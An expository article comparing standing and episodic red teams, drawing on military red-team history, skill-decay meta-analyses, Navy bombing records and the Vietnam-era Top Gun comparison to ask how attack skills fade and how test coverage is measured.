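# Standing and episodic red teams: how attack skills decay and how coverage is measured

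## What standing and episodic red-teaming are, and why the choice matters

A red team is a group that attacks its own side's systems, people or plans, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The practice comes from war games. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a table-top game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s, and the term spread to artificial intelligence after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

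The US Air Force's 64th Aggressor Squadron is a military example of a standing red team. It is an opposing force, a unit that plays the enemy in exercises. Its pilots do this full-time, flying F-16 fighters the way a likely adversary would so that other crews can train against them. The Air Force founded the squadron in 1972 because of heavy air-combat losses in Vietnam, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *64th Aggressor Squadron*. An episodic example from AI is the exercise hosted by the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, which Majumdar and colleagues describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. It lasted only as long as the conference.

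The difference matters because organisations act on what a red team fails to find. A team may report no serious weakness because the system is sound, because the attackers are out of practice, or because they spent their time on attacks that no real adversary would choose, and the report would look the same in each case.

### Standing, episodic and mixed arrangements

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted three kinds of red team in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003): stand-ins for an adversary, devil's advocates who challenge a plan, and advisory boards that offer independent judgment. Attack skill matters mainly for the stand-ins.

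A standing red team is made up of people whose continuing job is to attack. Episodic red-teaming is attack testing in separate engagements, by people who do other work in between or whom the organisation hires for the occasion. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity Red Team 101* reports that some security chiefs at larger organisations keep standing teams that attack constantly, while others contract outside experts once or twice a year.

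Four features separate these arrangements:

- hours of practice, meaning the time each member spends attacking in a year;
- the gaps between engagements, which set the retention interval, the time between the last practice and the next test of a skill;
- continuity of members from one engagement to the next;
- access to the target: what the team may see and touch, and for how long.

A textbook standing team works many hours with short gaps, keeps the same people and has lasting access to the system. These features don't always occur together. Consultants who visit a bank for two weeks a year may spend the other fifty attacking other banks, so they stay in practice even though their contact with this bank is episodic. An employee who leaves her desk twice a year to join an internal exercise knows the system well but hardly ever attacks anything. Calling both "episodic" hides the difference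 in how much they practise, which is probably what most affects how well they do.

A permanent programme can also use episodic teams. US missile-defence officials set up the Countermeasures Hands-On Program because they worried that they were neglecting crude countermeasures. When the Defense Science Board examined the programme, it had run for more than ten years and over a dozen missions. Each mission had new members, typically half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees, who received no classified information about the defences. They used commercial software, standard machine tools and commercial electronics to design devices to defeat the system, and often built them. Some of the devices went on to flight tests.

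The Navy's programme for the security of its ballistic-missile submarines was much closer to a standing team. Since the early 1970s, it had looked for ways an enemy could threaten the submarines, with stable funding and access to the details of the boats. The board considered that access vital in this case, but noted that a sponsor can vary access on purpose. The Missile Defense Agency did so with a team of only British citizens, who studied the American system from unclassified US material and foreign sources and had no direct contact with the people building it.

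Some arrangements mix these elements. An organisation can add occasional outsiders to a standing team, or give an outsider continuing access. An embedded evaluator, for example, is an outside tester with continuing access inside an AI developer, rather than access for a single test. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, built another mixture, the Persistent Cyber Opposing Force. *Cybersecurity*, DOT&E's account of fiscal year 2016, describes how the force organises existing military red teams into year-round campaigns.

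### Forgetting, turnover and obsolescence

A team's results can worsen through skill decay, the loss of trained performance after a period without practice. They can also worsen because skilled members leave, or through obsolescence, when targets, defences or adversaries change so that a skill loses its usefulness even though nobody has forgotten it.

Combat units face all of this too. The Defense Science Board's *Training for Future Conflicts* (2003) lists skill decay as one source of lost proficiency, alongside new technology, new kinds of war and the movement of people in and out of units. In the Army, this turnover often peaked just after a unit had finished its most demanding training, unless a war was imminent. The board drew the result as a "bathtub" curve, in which proficiency peaks briefly, falls, and stays low until the next round of training. The curve is notional and concerns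 combat units, but it illustrates why drill alone would not have kept those units ready, since the people who had drilled were leaving.

The Pentagon's cyber red teams fell behind even though they attacked constantly. By DOT&E's account, the department had an enviable share of master-level operators around 2009. Over the next seven years many of them left for private firms, often for better pay and a more relaxed workplace, while demand for red-team services more than doubled. The operators who stayed were so busy with this work that they had little time to train, and they could not keep pace with the tools and skills of advanced adversaries. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E still asks for cyber teams with full staffing and training in emerging attack techniques.

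Forgetting, turnover and obsolescence need different remedies. To prevent forgetting, a team has to practise each skill again before it fades. Turnover requires better retention, and records good enough for a newcomer to repeat an old attack without its inventor's help. Obsolescence requires current intelligence about what adversaries do, and time to learn it. An organisation that picks the wrong remedy can waste a good deal of money, for example on weekly drills that keep its team skilled at an attack the defenders may have blocked months ago.

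The submarine programme shows one way to avoid obsolescence. It kept a strong relationship with the intelligence agencies without becoming subordinate to them, and it changed what it studied as the threat changed. In the mid-1980s it turned to assessing the agencies' findings, and later to terrorism and security in port. The measure of success also changed. During the Cold War the Navy wanted its submarines to survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange, but afterwards it measured survival in days or months.

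A manager can tell the causes apart with some care. Suppose a team found eight of ten planted weaknesses last year and five of ten this year. Let the current team attack an unchanged copy of last year's system, with a new set of weaknesses of the old kind. If the veterans now find only five, they have probably forgotten something. If the veterans find eight and the newcomers five, turnover is the likelier cause. If everybody finds eight on the old system and five on the current one, the skill is intact and the target has moved. (With only ten weaknesses, a fall from eight to five could also be bad luck, so the manager should plant more.)

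### Threat replication and coverage

A skilled red team can still test the wrong things. Threat replication is how closely a red team reproduces the means, methods and persistence of a specified real adversary. Coverage is the share of the relevant threat that testing has exercised, counted and weighted by a stated method.

An online service might have ten equally important routes that real attackers could use to get in. If its standing team specialises in stolen passwords and gets in every time, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal, is 100 per cent. Coverage is only 10 per cent, because nobody has tried the other nine routes. If the service then hires a contractor who runs ready-made scripts against all ten routes in an afternoon, coverage by simple count rises to 100 per cent. But nobody has made an adaptive attack, one designed or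 revised against the particular defence under test, so a capable intruder might still get in by any of the ten routes. Neither percentage means much without a definition of what counts as a proper attempt.

AI testing already has the narrow version of this problem. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the products, users and surroundings those models work with. They also say that most testing is done only in English and that most AI experts overlook insiders. A tester could become extremely good at getting a chatbot to produce forbidden text without testing any of these neglected areas.

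A red team can fail to replicate a threat for reasons outside its control. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal year 2022, reports a large gap between advanced adversaries and the red teams that imitate them. Some of the gap was in tools and tactics. The rest came from too little time on the network, no plan for a coherent campaign from start to finish, and unrealistic rules of engagement, which more practice would not fix.

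Good replication also doesn't always require expert attackers. The missile-defence programme's sponsors feared an adversary with modest means, so it used young engineers, who could imitate that adversary better than specialists with secret knowledge.

### The case for each arrangement

A standing team practises all year, so its members have little time to forget their skills. They also remember past findings, so whoever found a vulnerability in March can return in June and check whether the repair holds. DOT&E considers this cycle of finding, fixing and verifying an effective way to improve networks quickly. Continuity also matters for AI systems because users and attackers change their behaviour after release. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want evaluation to continue well past the first exercise, although a succession of different teams could in principle do the work.

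The best evidence for standing arrangements comes from long campaigns. DOT&E says attackers in these campaigns have time to scout quietly and find entry points that a hurried team would miss in a one- or two-week exercise. In its 2016 account, the office wrote that its persistent force had identified serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had not found.

That is strong testimony, but it supports long access to a target much better than it supports continuous employment of the attackers. The persistent force drew on existing red teams, so its operators had more time on the network but had not suddenly become better practised. DOT&E also created the force itself, and its public account includes no count of the vulnerabilities. It describes the earlier exercises as less realistic as well as shorter.

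The first argument for episodic outside teams is that they are more independent. The Defense Science Board listed "capture" by the bureaucracy among the usual causes of red-team failure, including the self-inflicted kind, where a team tries to work out what its sponsor really wants. Outsiders with no career in the organisation have less to lose. The board thought that a one-off commission, created by Congress and chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, had perhaps affected the management of US missile defence more than any other outside effort. In 1998 its members examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the threat. The parallel is imperfect because they acted as devil's advocates rather than attackers. A permanent team can also be independent. The submarine programme answered to a senior official outside the submarines' own management, which probably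 protected it better than a short contract would have, since a consultant hoping for next year's business has reasons to be gentle.

New people also bring new ideas, whereas a team that attacks the same system for years may keep returning to the routes that once worked. This worry is sensible, but it rests on common sense rather than measurement. The young engineers in the missile-defence programme show that newcomers can produce working attacks. However, the board could not tell whether the programme had much impact on the defences, and attacks are of limited use if they don't lead to changes. Majumdar and colleagues note that harmful content and adversarial thinking can damage AI red-teamers' mental health and productivity, so short engagements may also protect the attackers.

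Cost is the least settled argument for using outsiders. A firm that needs two tests a year will pay less for two short contracts than for a permanent staff, but DOT&E judged its year-round format the more efficient use of scarce red-team staff. Both can be true if the short contracts cost less in total but achieve less per expert hour.

### The comparison that would settle it

An ideal study would randomly assign matched teams of similarly skilled attackers to different schedules with equal total hours. For example, each member might attack for 240 hours in a year, with half the teams working 20 hours every month and the other half working two blocks of three full weeks, six months apart. At the end, every team would attack a system it had never seen, in which the researchers had hidden weaknesses of known severity. The episodic teams must take this test at the end of a gap, without practicing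 first, because that is how they would start a real assignment. The scorers should not know which team followed which schedule.

The researchers could add conditions to isolate the other causes of decline. They could measure the effect of turnover by replacing half the members of some teams midway, and the effect of obsolescence by changing the defences that other teams face. They would need to hold access constant throughout, since DOT&E's experience suggests that access alone can make a large difference.

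An organisation with a standing team is mainly paying for more hours, and a study that gave both kinds of team equal hours would also remove that difference. Researchers could learn from such a study whether the schedule matters, but they would have to repeat it with equal budgets to learn which arrangement to pay for.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose teams on the same schedule typically differ by 15 percentage points in the share of weaknesses they find (the standard deviation), and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between schedules. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the usual formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/10)², or about 36 teams on each schedule. With four people in a team, that comes to roughly 69,000 hours of attacking, or about 35 working years. The Pentagon already cannot hire people who do this work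 fast enough.

DOT&E's comparison of long and short campaigns is far from this design, because the office did not match the hours and the realism of the tests changed along with their length. The rest of the evidence is also indirect and has to come from settings that reproduce only part of the problem. The first is the laboratory, where an experimenter can at least set the gap between practice and test.

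## Laboratory studies of skill loss without practice

In a retention study, researchers train people on a task, test them when training ends, keep them away from the task for a set time and then test them again. The drop in scores between the two tests is the skill decay. The people and the task stay the same, so turnover and obsolescence can't explain the drop. Laboratory studies are therefore well suited to studying forgetting, but not the other problems a red team can have.

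Studies score performance in different units, such as seconds, errors or points, so reviewers convert each loss to an effect size, d, to combine the results. The effect size is the average score after the gap minus the average at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose a class of trainee attackers finds an average of 70 out of 100 planted flaws at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10, and 62 on returning six months later. Then d is (62 − 70)/10, or −0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average returning trainee does worse than about 79 per cent of the class did when the course ended.

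An effect size measures the loss relative to the spread of scores, not the percentage of skill lost. If the scores in that class had spread twice as widely, the same loss of eight flaws would give a d of only −0.4. The value of d also depends on the formula used. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, simulated studies in which people's scores before and after the gap were strongly correlated. One common formula gave an average d of −1.07 and another gave −2.59, so figures from different papers are hard to compare unless the researchers calculated d in the same way.

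### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) provides the standard early estimate of skill loss without practice. This meta-analysis pooled 189 data points from 53 articles and reported losses ranging from d = −0.01 immediately after training to d = −1.4 after more than a year without practice.

The detailed results are much less regular than those two numbers suggest. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations for gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, and 1.27 for gaps of more than a year. The last figure rests on just three data points and doesn't match the 1.4 in the paper's abstract. The tasks probably differed between studies with short gaps and studies with long ones, which would hide much of the effect of time.

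The d of −1.4 after a year puts the average participant below about 92 per cent of the group's scores at the end of training. Arthur and colleagues misread this statistic when they write that the average participant was performing at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats the gap without practice as a continuous number of months, whereas the 1998 review sorted gaps into eight groups of uneven width. Loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 a month on measures of speed and on mixed measures. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed measures.

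Tatel's dissertation reports the same monthly rates from the same number of sources and illustrates their scale. A person who scores in the middle of the group at the end of training and then loses one standard deviation drops to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores. Accuracy declines by that much in nine to twelve months.

The difference between 0.08 and 0.06 is too small to be statistically reliable. Speed and accuracy are also hard to separate, because people can trade one for the other. An attacker who is out of practice and works cautiously may be as accurate as before but take twice as long, and an experimenter who counts only errors would miss the loss.

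The 6.5-month figure is only a rough guide. In Tatel's main analysis, 44 per cent of the gaps were shorter than a week and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year, so the estimates for long absences rest on few studies. Gap length explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between studies in accuracy loss and about 5 per cent of the variation in speed loss. Much of the rest presumably depends on what people learned and how well they learned it.

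Accuracy on real-world tasks, such as medical procedures and sports, faded more slowly than accuracy on artificial laboratory tasks, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. That difference is larger than the average monthly loss, so the pooled rate probably overstates how quickly people lose the skills of a trade. People who had even a few chances to perform during the break, or had already taken one retention test, lost 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy a month than others did. Tatel found no clear benefit for speed.

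### From motor skills to planning an attack

The 2025 meta-analysis covers procedural skills with a motor component, which require people to use their hands or bodies. Tatel excluded tasks such as visual search, memorising syllables and answering multiple-choice questions. Picking a lock during a physical break-in clearly fits the definition. Typing a familiar series of commands fits loosely, though the typing isn't really the hard part. Choosing which of forty servers to attack, or noticing that an error message reveals something useful, doesn't fit at all.

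In the 1998 review, which did include mental tasks, people lost an average of 1.15 standard deviations on those tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Tatel's reanalysis is consistent with that difference. Tatel applied the 1998 method to studies from the same period, but only those on motor skills, and found an accuracy loss of just 0.13 standard deviations for gaps of a week or less, compared with about 1.01 in the 1998 review. The two collections of studies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the early loss in the 1998 review came from facts and mental tasks. An attacker who has been away for a fortnight may still work quickly at the keyboard but have forgotten which option makes a scanning tool run quietly.

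Occasional attackers may be partly protected from this loss because planning an attack is also complex, and people seem to retain complex skills better than simple ones. Tatel describes an earlier meta-analysis of job-related training in which people lost 0.50 standard deviations on tasks with few distinct steps and 0.26 on tasks with many. The gap was wider between stable tasks, where people lost 0.61, and highly changeable ones, where they lost 0.20. Tatel's own results lean the same way, although several of the differences are too small to be reliable. The usual explanation is that people have to think harder to learn a complex task and so learn it more thoroughly.

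Tasks that required close sequencing and timing were an exception to this pattern in the earlier meta-analysis. People lost more skill on them, with losses rising from 0.29 to 0.45 standard deviations. This matters for red teams because many intrusions require close sequencing and timing, and an attacker who takes the right steps in the wrong order can alert the defenders.

A more serious objection is that complex tasks take longer to perform, which gives people time to relearn during the test. Someone who returns to a two-hour simulation may do badly for twenty minutes and well for the remaining hundred, and the average score would hide most of the loss. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reports an experiment on this problem with 150 participants, a one-month gap and four tasks, two of them air-traffic-control simulations. Different ways of measuring and analysing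 the results led to biased estimates of decay, especially when people were relearning. Tatel dealt with relearning by using only the first trial after the gap wherever a study reported it.

The advantage of complex tasks may be partly an artefact of long tests, which give people time to relearn. For a red team, relearning during the test is sometimes acceptable. A slow first week hardly matters in a three-month engagement, but the result of a five-day engagement depends almost entirely on how well the team performs at the start.

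Skill loss also depends on the conditions of the retest. In the 1998 review, people retested in the same setting and with the same protocol lost 0.94 standard deviations, while those who met a changed setting or protocol lost 2.07. The second figure is based on only four data points, so its exact size means little, but a larger loss under changed conditions is plausible. A red team nearly always returns to changed conditions, either new software at the same client or a new client.

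Experienced attackers probably forget more slowly than a student who learned a simulation in an afternoon. According to Tatel, most people don't train long enough to perform a skill automatically, with little effort or attention. Someone who has attacked networks for eight years may well have done so, which would slow their forgetting. Records of working professionals, such as the US Navy's bombing data, are a better guide to how experienced attackers lose skill.

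Tatel sorted tasks into laboratory, medical and dental, sporting, military and transport, and miscellaneous groups, with no separate group for computer security. Applying the monthly rates to hackers therefore means extrapolating from other kinds of tasks. Researchers could get better, direct evidence by teaching people to find and exploit software flaws, waiting six months, and then scoring only their first few hours of work on new flaws of the same kind.

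### Teams that restart together

Red teamers mostly work in teams, but there is much less research on how teams lose skills than on how individuals do. For *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (2024), Arthur, Naber and colleagues searched for papers on skill decay published from 2012 to mid-2024 and found 67 on individuals and three on teams. They then ran an experiment with 81 undergraduates in 27 teams of three.

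The task was a computer simulation of an explosion on an offshore oil rig. Students moved rig workers, helicopters and boats to rescue survivors and shut off oil valves, scoring up to 600 points in a ten-minute mission. Each student controlled one of the three groups in team missions and all three in solo missions. They trained on both kinds of mission for five hours over two days, and came back after an average gap of about 73 days.

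On their return, 17 teams began with a solo mission for each member and then played as a team, while the other ten began as a team. In the researchers' statistical model, the team score of those that began as a team fell from 207 points at the end of training to 114 on the first mission back, a loss of 93. The score of the teams that began with solo missions fell from 234 to 199, a loss of 35. Individual scores fell by about 54 points in either order, so playing a team mission first had no measurable effect on solo performance.

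Arthur and colleagues' explanation is that a solo mission forces each person to do all three jobs, so members relearn both their own role and what their colleagues need from them. For a red team, the equivalent might be having each member run a small intrusion from start to finish before the group returns to its usual specialisms.

The members who practised alone had forgotten no less during the gap than the teams that restarted together, but they had played for ten minutes before the team mission. The 35-point loss is therefore what remained after a short refresher. The experiment can't show whether solo practice works better than the same amount of team practice, because the teams that restarted together had no practice before the researchers scored their first mission.

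The difference was large, at 1.07 standard deviations, but plausible values ranged from 0.29 to 1.84. Only ten teams restarted together, and the researchers hadn't planned to look for the effect. The students also had no contact outside the laboratory, unlike colleagues who have worked together for years. Arthur and colleagues want the finding replicated before anyone relies on it.

Earlier experiments complicate the advice to practise alone. Three-person crews controlling a simulated drone lost some of their coordination within ten weeks. Differences in how the members interacted explained more of the loss in team performance than differences in individual competence did, and solo practice can't do much to improve interaction. Three consultants who spent the past year attacking with other colleagues may therefore coordinate poorly when a firm assembles them for a job, even if each is in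 excellent practice.

The most useful finding for episodic teams may be that everyone recovered within one two-hour session. On raw averages, the teams scored 279 at the end of training, 211 on their first team mission after the break and 299 on their third. Individual scores fell from 141 to 86, then rose to 162.

Fast relearning is also one of the oldest results in the field. Tatel describes a psychologist who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. He and other early experimenters usually couldn't match their old scores at first, but they relearned a skill faster than they had first learned it.

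### What a yearly or quarterly exercise leaves

A simple calculation can illustrate what these rates could mean for a practice schedule, though the rates do not come from red teams. It assumes that a team loses half its training gain in 6.5 months without practice, as people did on measures of accuracy, and that every exercise fully restores the skill.

If the loss is linear, the whole gain disappears in 13 months, and the share left after t months is 1 − t/13. A team that exercises once a year starts its next exercise with about 8 per cent of the gain (1 − 12/13), while a quarterly team starts with about 77 per cent (1 − 3/13).

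If the loss is exponential, the team loses the same fraction of its remaining gain each month. The share left after t months is 0.5^(t/6.5), so the yearly team starts with about 28 per cent of its gain left and the quarterly team with about 73 per cent.

A third possible estimate comes from the line Tatel fitted to the accuracy results. The line drops 0.25 standard deviations immediately and then 0.08 a month, for a total loss of 0.77 at 6.5 months. If that loss is half the training gain, the full gain was about 1.54.

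| Gap since last exercise | Straight line | Exponential | Early drop, then straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 months | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| 6 months | 54% | 53% | 53% |
| 12 months | 8% | 28% | 21% |

The three curves agree at six months because the calculation sets them equal at 6.5 months, but they differ widely at twelve. On the straight line, a yearly exercise is nearly useless as maintenance because the team has to relearn almost everything, while on the exponential curve more than a quarter of the skill remains. Moving from yearly to quarterly exercises raises the skill retained at the start of the next exercise by 69 percentage points on the straight line and 45 on the exponential curve, for the same extra cost.

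The shape of the curve also matters for short gaps. If skill drops early, a team that practises every month still starts each exercise having lost about a fifth of its gain, so it would benefit from a warm-up before anything important. On the other two curves, it has lost no more than a tenth.

The research doesn't establish what curve skill loss follows over time. Tatel found that curved functions fitted speed and mixed measures no better than a straight line. They fitted accuracy better, but showed skill rising again at some gap lengths, which makes little sense without practice, so Tatel kept the straight line. That line can't hold indefinitely either, because extending it past 13 months would put people below their level before training, whereas the typist still had a head start after two years.

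The calculation assumes that an exercise restores all lost skill, which makes both schedules look better than they are. A red team can't rehearse every technique in one exercise, and skill in the techniques it leaves out continues to fade. The calculation also assumes that the tenth refresher has no more lasting effect than the first. If repeated practice makes a skill more durable, less would be lost in later gaps than the table suggests. The evidence on this is mixed. One earlier meta-analysis found a moderate benefit from training beyond proficiency, while the 1998 review found little effect, but 83 per cent of the review's data points had no information on extra training.

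### Standing practice or a refresher

This research gives a good reason to avoid long gaps in practice, but a much weaker reason to employ a standing team. People who don't practise for a year probably lose much of what they learned, but they can relearn it faster than they first learned it. If a refresher before each engagement restores the skill, an episodic team can start the engagement as skilled as a standing one.

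However, a refresher may take many hours. In the oil-rig experiment, the original course took five hours and the refresher took two hours of missions, or 40 per cent as long. At that ratio, someone with 200 hours of attack training would need 80 hours of refresher before each engagement, or 160 hours a year for two engagements. The ratio may be too high, since the students had passed their old scores by the end of the session, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer training. A standing member who attacks for 20 hours a month spends 240 hours a year, but unlike refresher hours, those hours also test real systems.

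Many organisations unknowingly pay for an episodic red team to relearn its skills during the test. If a team has ten working days on a network and spends the first three getting its skills back, the client loses 30 per cent of the test. An organisation could ask the team to relearn those skills on a practice system beforehand, both individually and as a group, and to show that it can still break into a target of known difficulty.

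This applies mainly to people who rarely attack between exercises, and much less to consultants who stay in practice through work for other clients. Arthur and colleagues note that military reservists also have long gaps, since they may train formally only once or twice a year, yet have to perform with little or no refresher when called up.

A refresher also requires notice, and somebody has to know which skills the team will need. An organisation that can name the target a month ahead can probably use episodic attackers if they get a proper refresher. The laboratory evidence favours a standing team mainly where attackers must start at a few days' notice or keep more techniques ready than they could refresh in time.

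## Military records of how fast combat skills fade

Most laboratory studies of forgetting follow beginners who learned a task in a few hours, but armed forces keep scores on professionals with years of experience. A few of these scores were recorded before and after a break in practice. The most useful are from the naval air station at Fallon, Nevada, where US Navy pilots took an intensive course in attacking ground targets before they deployed.

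### Bombing accuracy after Fallon

The Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001) describes a Center for Naval Analyses review of 241 bombing runs by F/A-18 pilots. When they arrived at Fallon, the pilots missed the target by an average of about 200 feet. The first four flight hours of training halved that error, and after 14 hours it was about 60 feet. About 45 days after the pilots left, it was back to 200 feet.

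That is far faster than the laboratory rates would suggest. On the three decay curves calculated from those rates, a pilot would keep 76 to 88 per cent of the gain after 45 days, and so miss by 76 to 94 feet.

The board drew a smooth forgetting curve between the end of the course and the later test, but warned that the shape was only a guess. Forgetting is hard to track because every test is also practice. Four hours of flying can halve a pilot's error, so one or two test runs will restore a good part of the skill whose loss the researcher is trying to measure. The Navy could avoid this by dividing pilots into groups and testing each group only once, after a different gap.

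The board's summary also omits the number of pilots and whether they flew the later runs at the same range, with the same bombs and in similar weather. If they flew them somewhere else, part of their apparent loss of skill may have come from no longer having Fallon's familiar targets. A red team that has spent a month inside one company's network has the same problem, because some of what it learned is where that company keeps things rather than how to attack.

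The pilots fell back only to the level they had on arrival, when they were already well trained. The board says that such a base of skill stays with people for years, and that a few weeks of refresher training can bring back even complex skills such as flying. Long experience therefore probably protects the basics, as the laboratory work implied. It didn't protect the extra accuracy the pilots had just gained, even though they were serving naval aviators whose job was still to fly.

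### The 1998 strikes on Iraq

The board found a similar drop in combat. Navy air wings training at Fallon hit 30 per cent of their targets in the first week and 70 per cent in the third. About four months later, on the first night of the 1998 bombing of Iraq, Navy crews hit 40 per cent. By the third night they were hitting 70 per cent again.

If forgetting explains all of this, the crews kept a quarter of their 40-point gain and then recovered the rest in three nights, compared with three weeks for the original course. This fits the laboratory finding that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

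But a war doesn't repeat the conditions of a training course. On the first night the defenders still have all their radars and missiles, and crews under fire for the first time may bomb badly without having forgotten anything. By the third night earlier strikes may have knocked out some of the defences, and the planners know more about the targets and may have moved on to easier ones. Any of these changes could raise the score from 40 to 70 per cent. The board calls the Iraq data less "uncontaminated" than its evidence from Vietnam, and the board gives percentages without the number of targets.

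A fairer test would compare crews who attacked similar targets on the same night but had left Fallon at different times. If forgetting were the cause, crews who had left a month earlier should do better than those who had left six months earlier.

Episodic red teams have the same difficulty explaining a poor first week. A team that struggles mainly because it doesn't know the target needs earlier access to it, and won't gain much from rehearsing on a practice system.

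### The Top Gun comparison

Fallon's course copied the Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as Top Gun, which the Navy set up near San Diego in late 1968. American fighters had been doing badly against North Vietnamese MiGs, and a halt in the bombing gave the Navy and the Air Force more than three years to improve. According to *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020), the Air Force turned mainly to technology, while the Navy changed its missiles, its tactics and above all its training.

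Top Gun students spent 75 hours in the classroom and 45 in the air, flying against instructors whose aircraft resembled MiGs in size and performance. By mid-1972, more than 200 had completed the course and returned to teach their squadrons.

According to the Defense Science Board, the Navy and the Air Force each shot down about two MiGs for every aircraft they lost before 1969. Between 1970 and 1973, the Navy's ratio rose to 12.5:1 while the Air Force's stayed at 2:1. *US Combat Training, Operational Art, and Strategic Competence* (Watts, 2008) compares only Navy F-4 fighters, in the last 13 months of the first bombing campaign and in a 13-month period in 1972–73. Watts considers this about as close to a controlled experiment as combat can offer, because the Navy flew the same type of aircraft over the same areas against the same enemy in both periods.

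| Force and period | MiGs shot down | Aircraft lost to MiGs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy F-4s, October 1967 to October 1968 | 3 | 6 | 0.5:1 |
| Navy F-4s, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 | 2 | 12:1 |
| Air Force, October 1967 to March 1968 | 27 | 24 | 1.1:1 |
| Air Force, January 1972 to January 1973 | 48 | 24 | 2:1 |

The Air Force's ratio "stayed" at 2:1 only when measured from its 1965–1968 average. Measured from its bad winter of 1967–68, the ratio also improved, but by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 24 for the Navy.

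The numbers are also small. Two more losses in 1972 would have cut the Navy's ratio from 12:1 to 6:1. Chance would produce a gap this wide only about one time in a hundred if each shoot-down were an independent event with the same odds for both services, but the shoot-downs weren't independent. William Sayers, a former Air Force officer and intelligence analyst, points out in a 2018 HistoryNet article that the Navy scored eight of its victories on a single day, 10 May 1972, seven of them over the older MiG-17. By his count, the Navy shot down 11 MiGs and lost three aircraft in the rest of the war, a ratio of 3.7:1.

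Sayers thinks radar and geography explain the gap between the services better than training does. The Navy attacked from the sea, mostly near the coast, where radar ships could warn its pilots of approaching MiGs. The Air Force flew overland from Thailand with patchy radar cover, and MiG-21s could slip in behind its formations. Post-war analysis found that in 81 per cent of American air combat losses, the crew never saw the attack coming or saw it too late to defend themselves. Air Force people said much the same at the time. Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* quotes the fighter ace Steve Ritchie, who called it "useless" to fly as an escort without radar warning.

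In August 1972 the Air Force opened Teaball, a control centre that combined radar with intercepted communications and sent warnings to pilots. From then on, according to HistoryNet, Air Force patrols hunting MiGs shot down 15 and lost one. The Navy's patrols managed 8.7:1 over the whole Top Gun period. The Air Force had no Top Gun of its own, so its late success is a serious problem for anyone who gives training all the credit. (A ratio of 15:1 does rest on a single loss, and one more would have halved it.)

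Radar does much less to explain why the Navy improved on its own earlier record, so something else must have changed by 1972. Angevine says the Navy upgraded its radar ships in early 1967, so its pilots already had good warning during the miserable year that followed.

A better missile is one possible explanation. The Navy fired its new version of the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile 50 times and scored 23 kills, while the Air Force attempted 31 launches of its own new version and scored four. At the Air Force's rate, the Navy's 50 shots would have brought down six or seven MiGs. But a missile's success also depends on whether the pilot fires it from a good position, which was part of what Top Gun taught, so hit counts can't separate the effect of a better missile from that of pilots who knew when to use it. Top Gun instructors also told students to avoid the Sparrow, an unreliable radar-guided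 missile that Air Force crews continued to trust.

The Air Force and Navy also rotated their crews differently. The Air Force sent crews home after a year or 100 missions and wouldn't require a pilot to serve a second tour until every pilot had served one. As a result, its fighter pilots' average experience in their type of aircraft fell from more than 500 hours in 1965 to 240 by June 1968. Navy pilots returned for repeated cruises, so a fairly small group did most of the fighting and kept what it had learned. This continuity is a large part of the case for a standing red team, but the Navy also had a new school and a new missile, so the effects are hard to separate.

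Angevine weighs most of these explanations and still judges training to be the key difference, partly because Air Force crews gave it as the main reason in interviews after the war. That seems a fair reading of the Navy's improvement. But it doesn't justify crediting Top Gun with a sixfold or 24-fold gain, because Captain Frank Ault, who led the Navy's 1968 investigation, found no single cause for the poor results and made 242 recommendations.

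The comparison measures how much people gained from training and provides only one hint about how fast they lost it. The first class graduated in April 1969, three years before the heavy fighting resumed. At the rate of decline seen at Fallon, its advantage should have vanished long before then. Presumably it lasted because the graduates kept practising and taught the people around them.

### Flying hours and the right kind of practice

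Total hours are a poor guide to whether somebody is practising the skill that matters. The Defense Science Board reports that, in a large sample of qualified Navy pilots, a 20 per cent change in average flying hours improved carrier landings by only 4 per cent. Its explanation is that fighting consists of layers of skill, from landing the aircraft up to beating an opponent who fights back, and that people improve quickly when they begin on a layer and slowly afterwards. Qualified pilots had already learned most of what they would learn about landing, but many had barely started on air combat.

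Before the Vietnam War, Air Force pilots flew more than 100 practice missions against ground targets in a standard six-month training period, but only six against other aircraft. Their dogfighting skills could fade even though they flew constantly.

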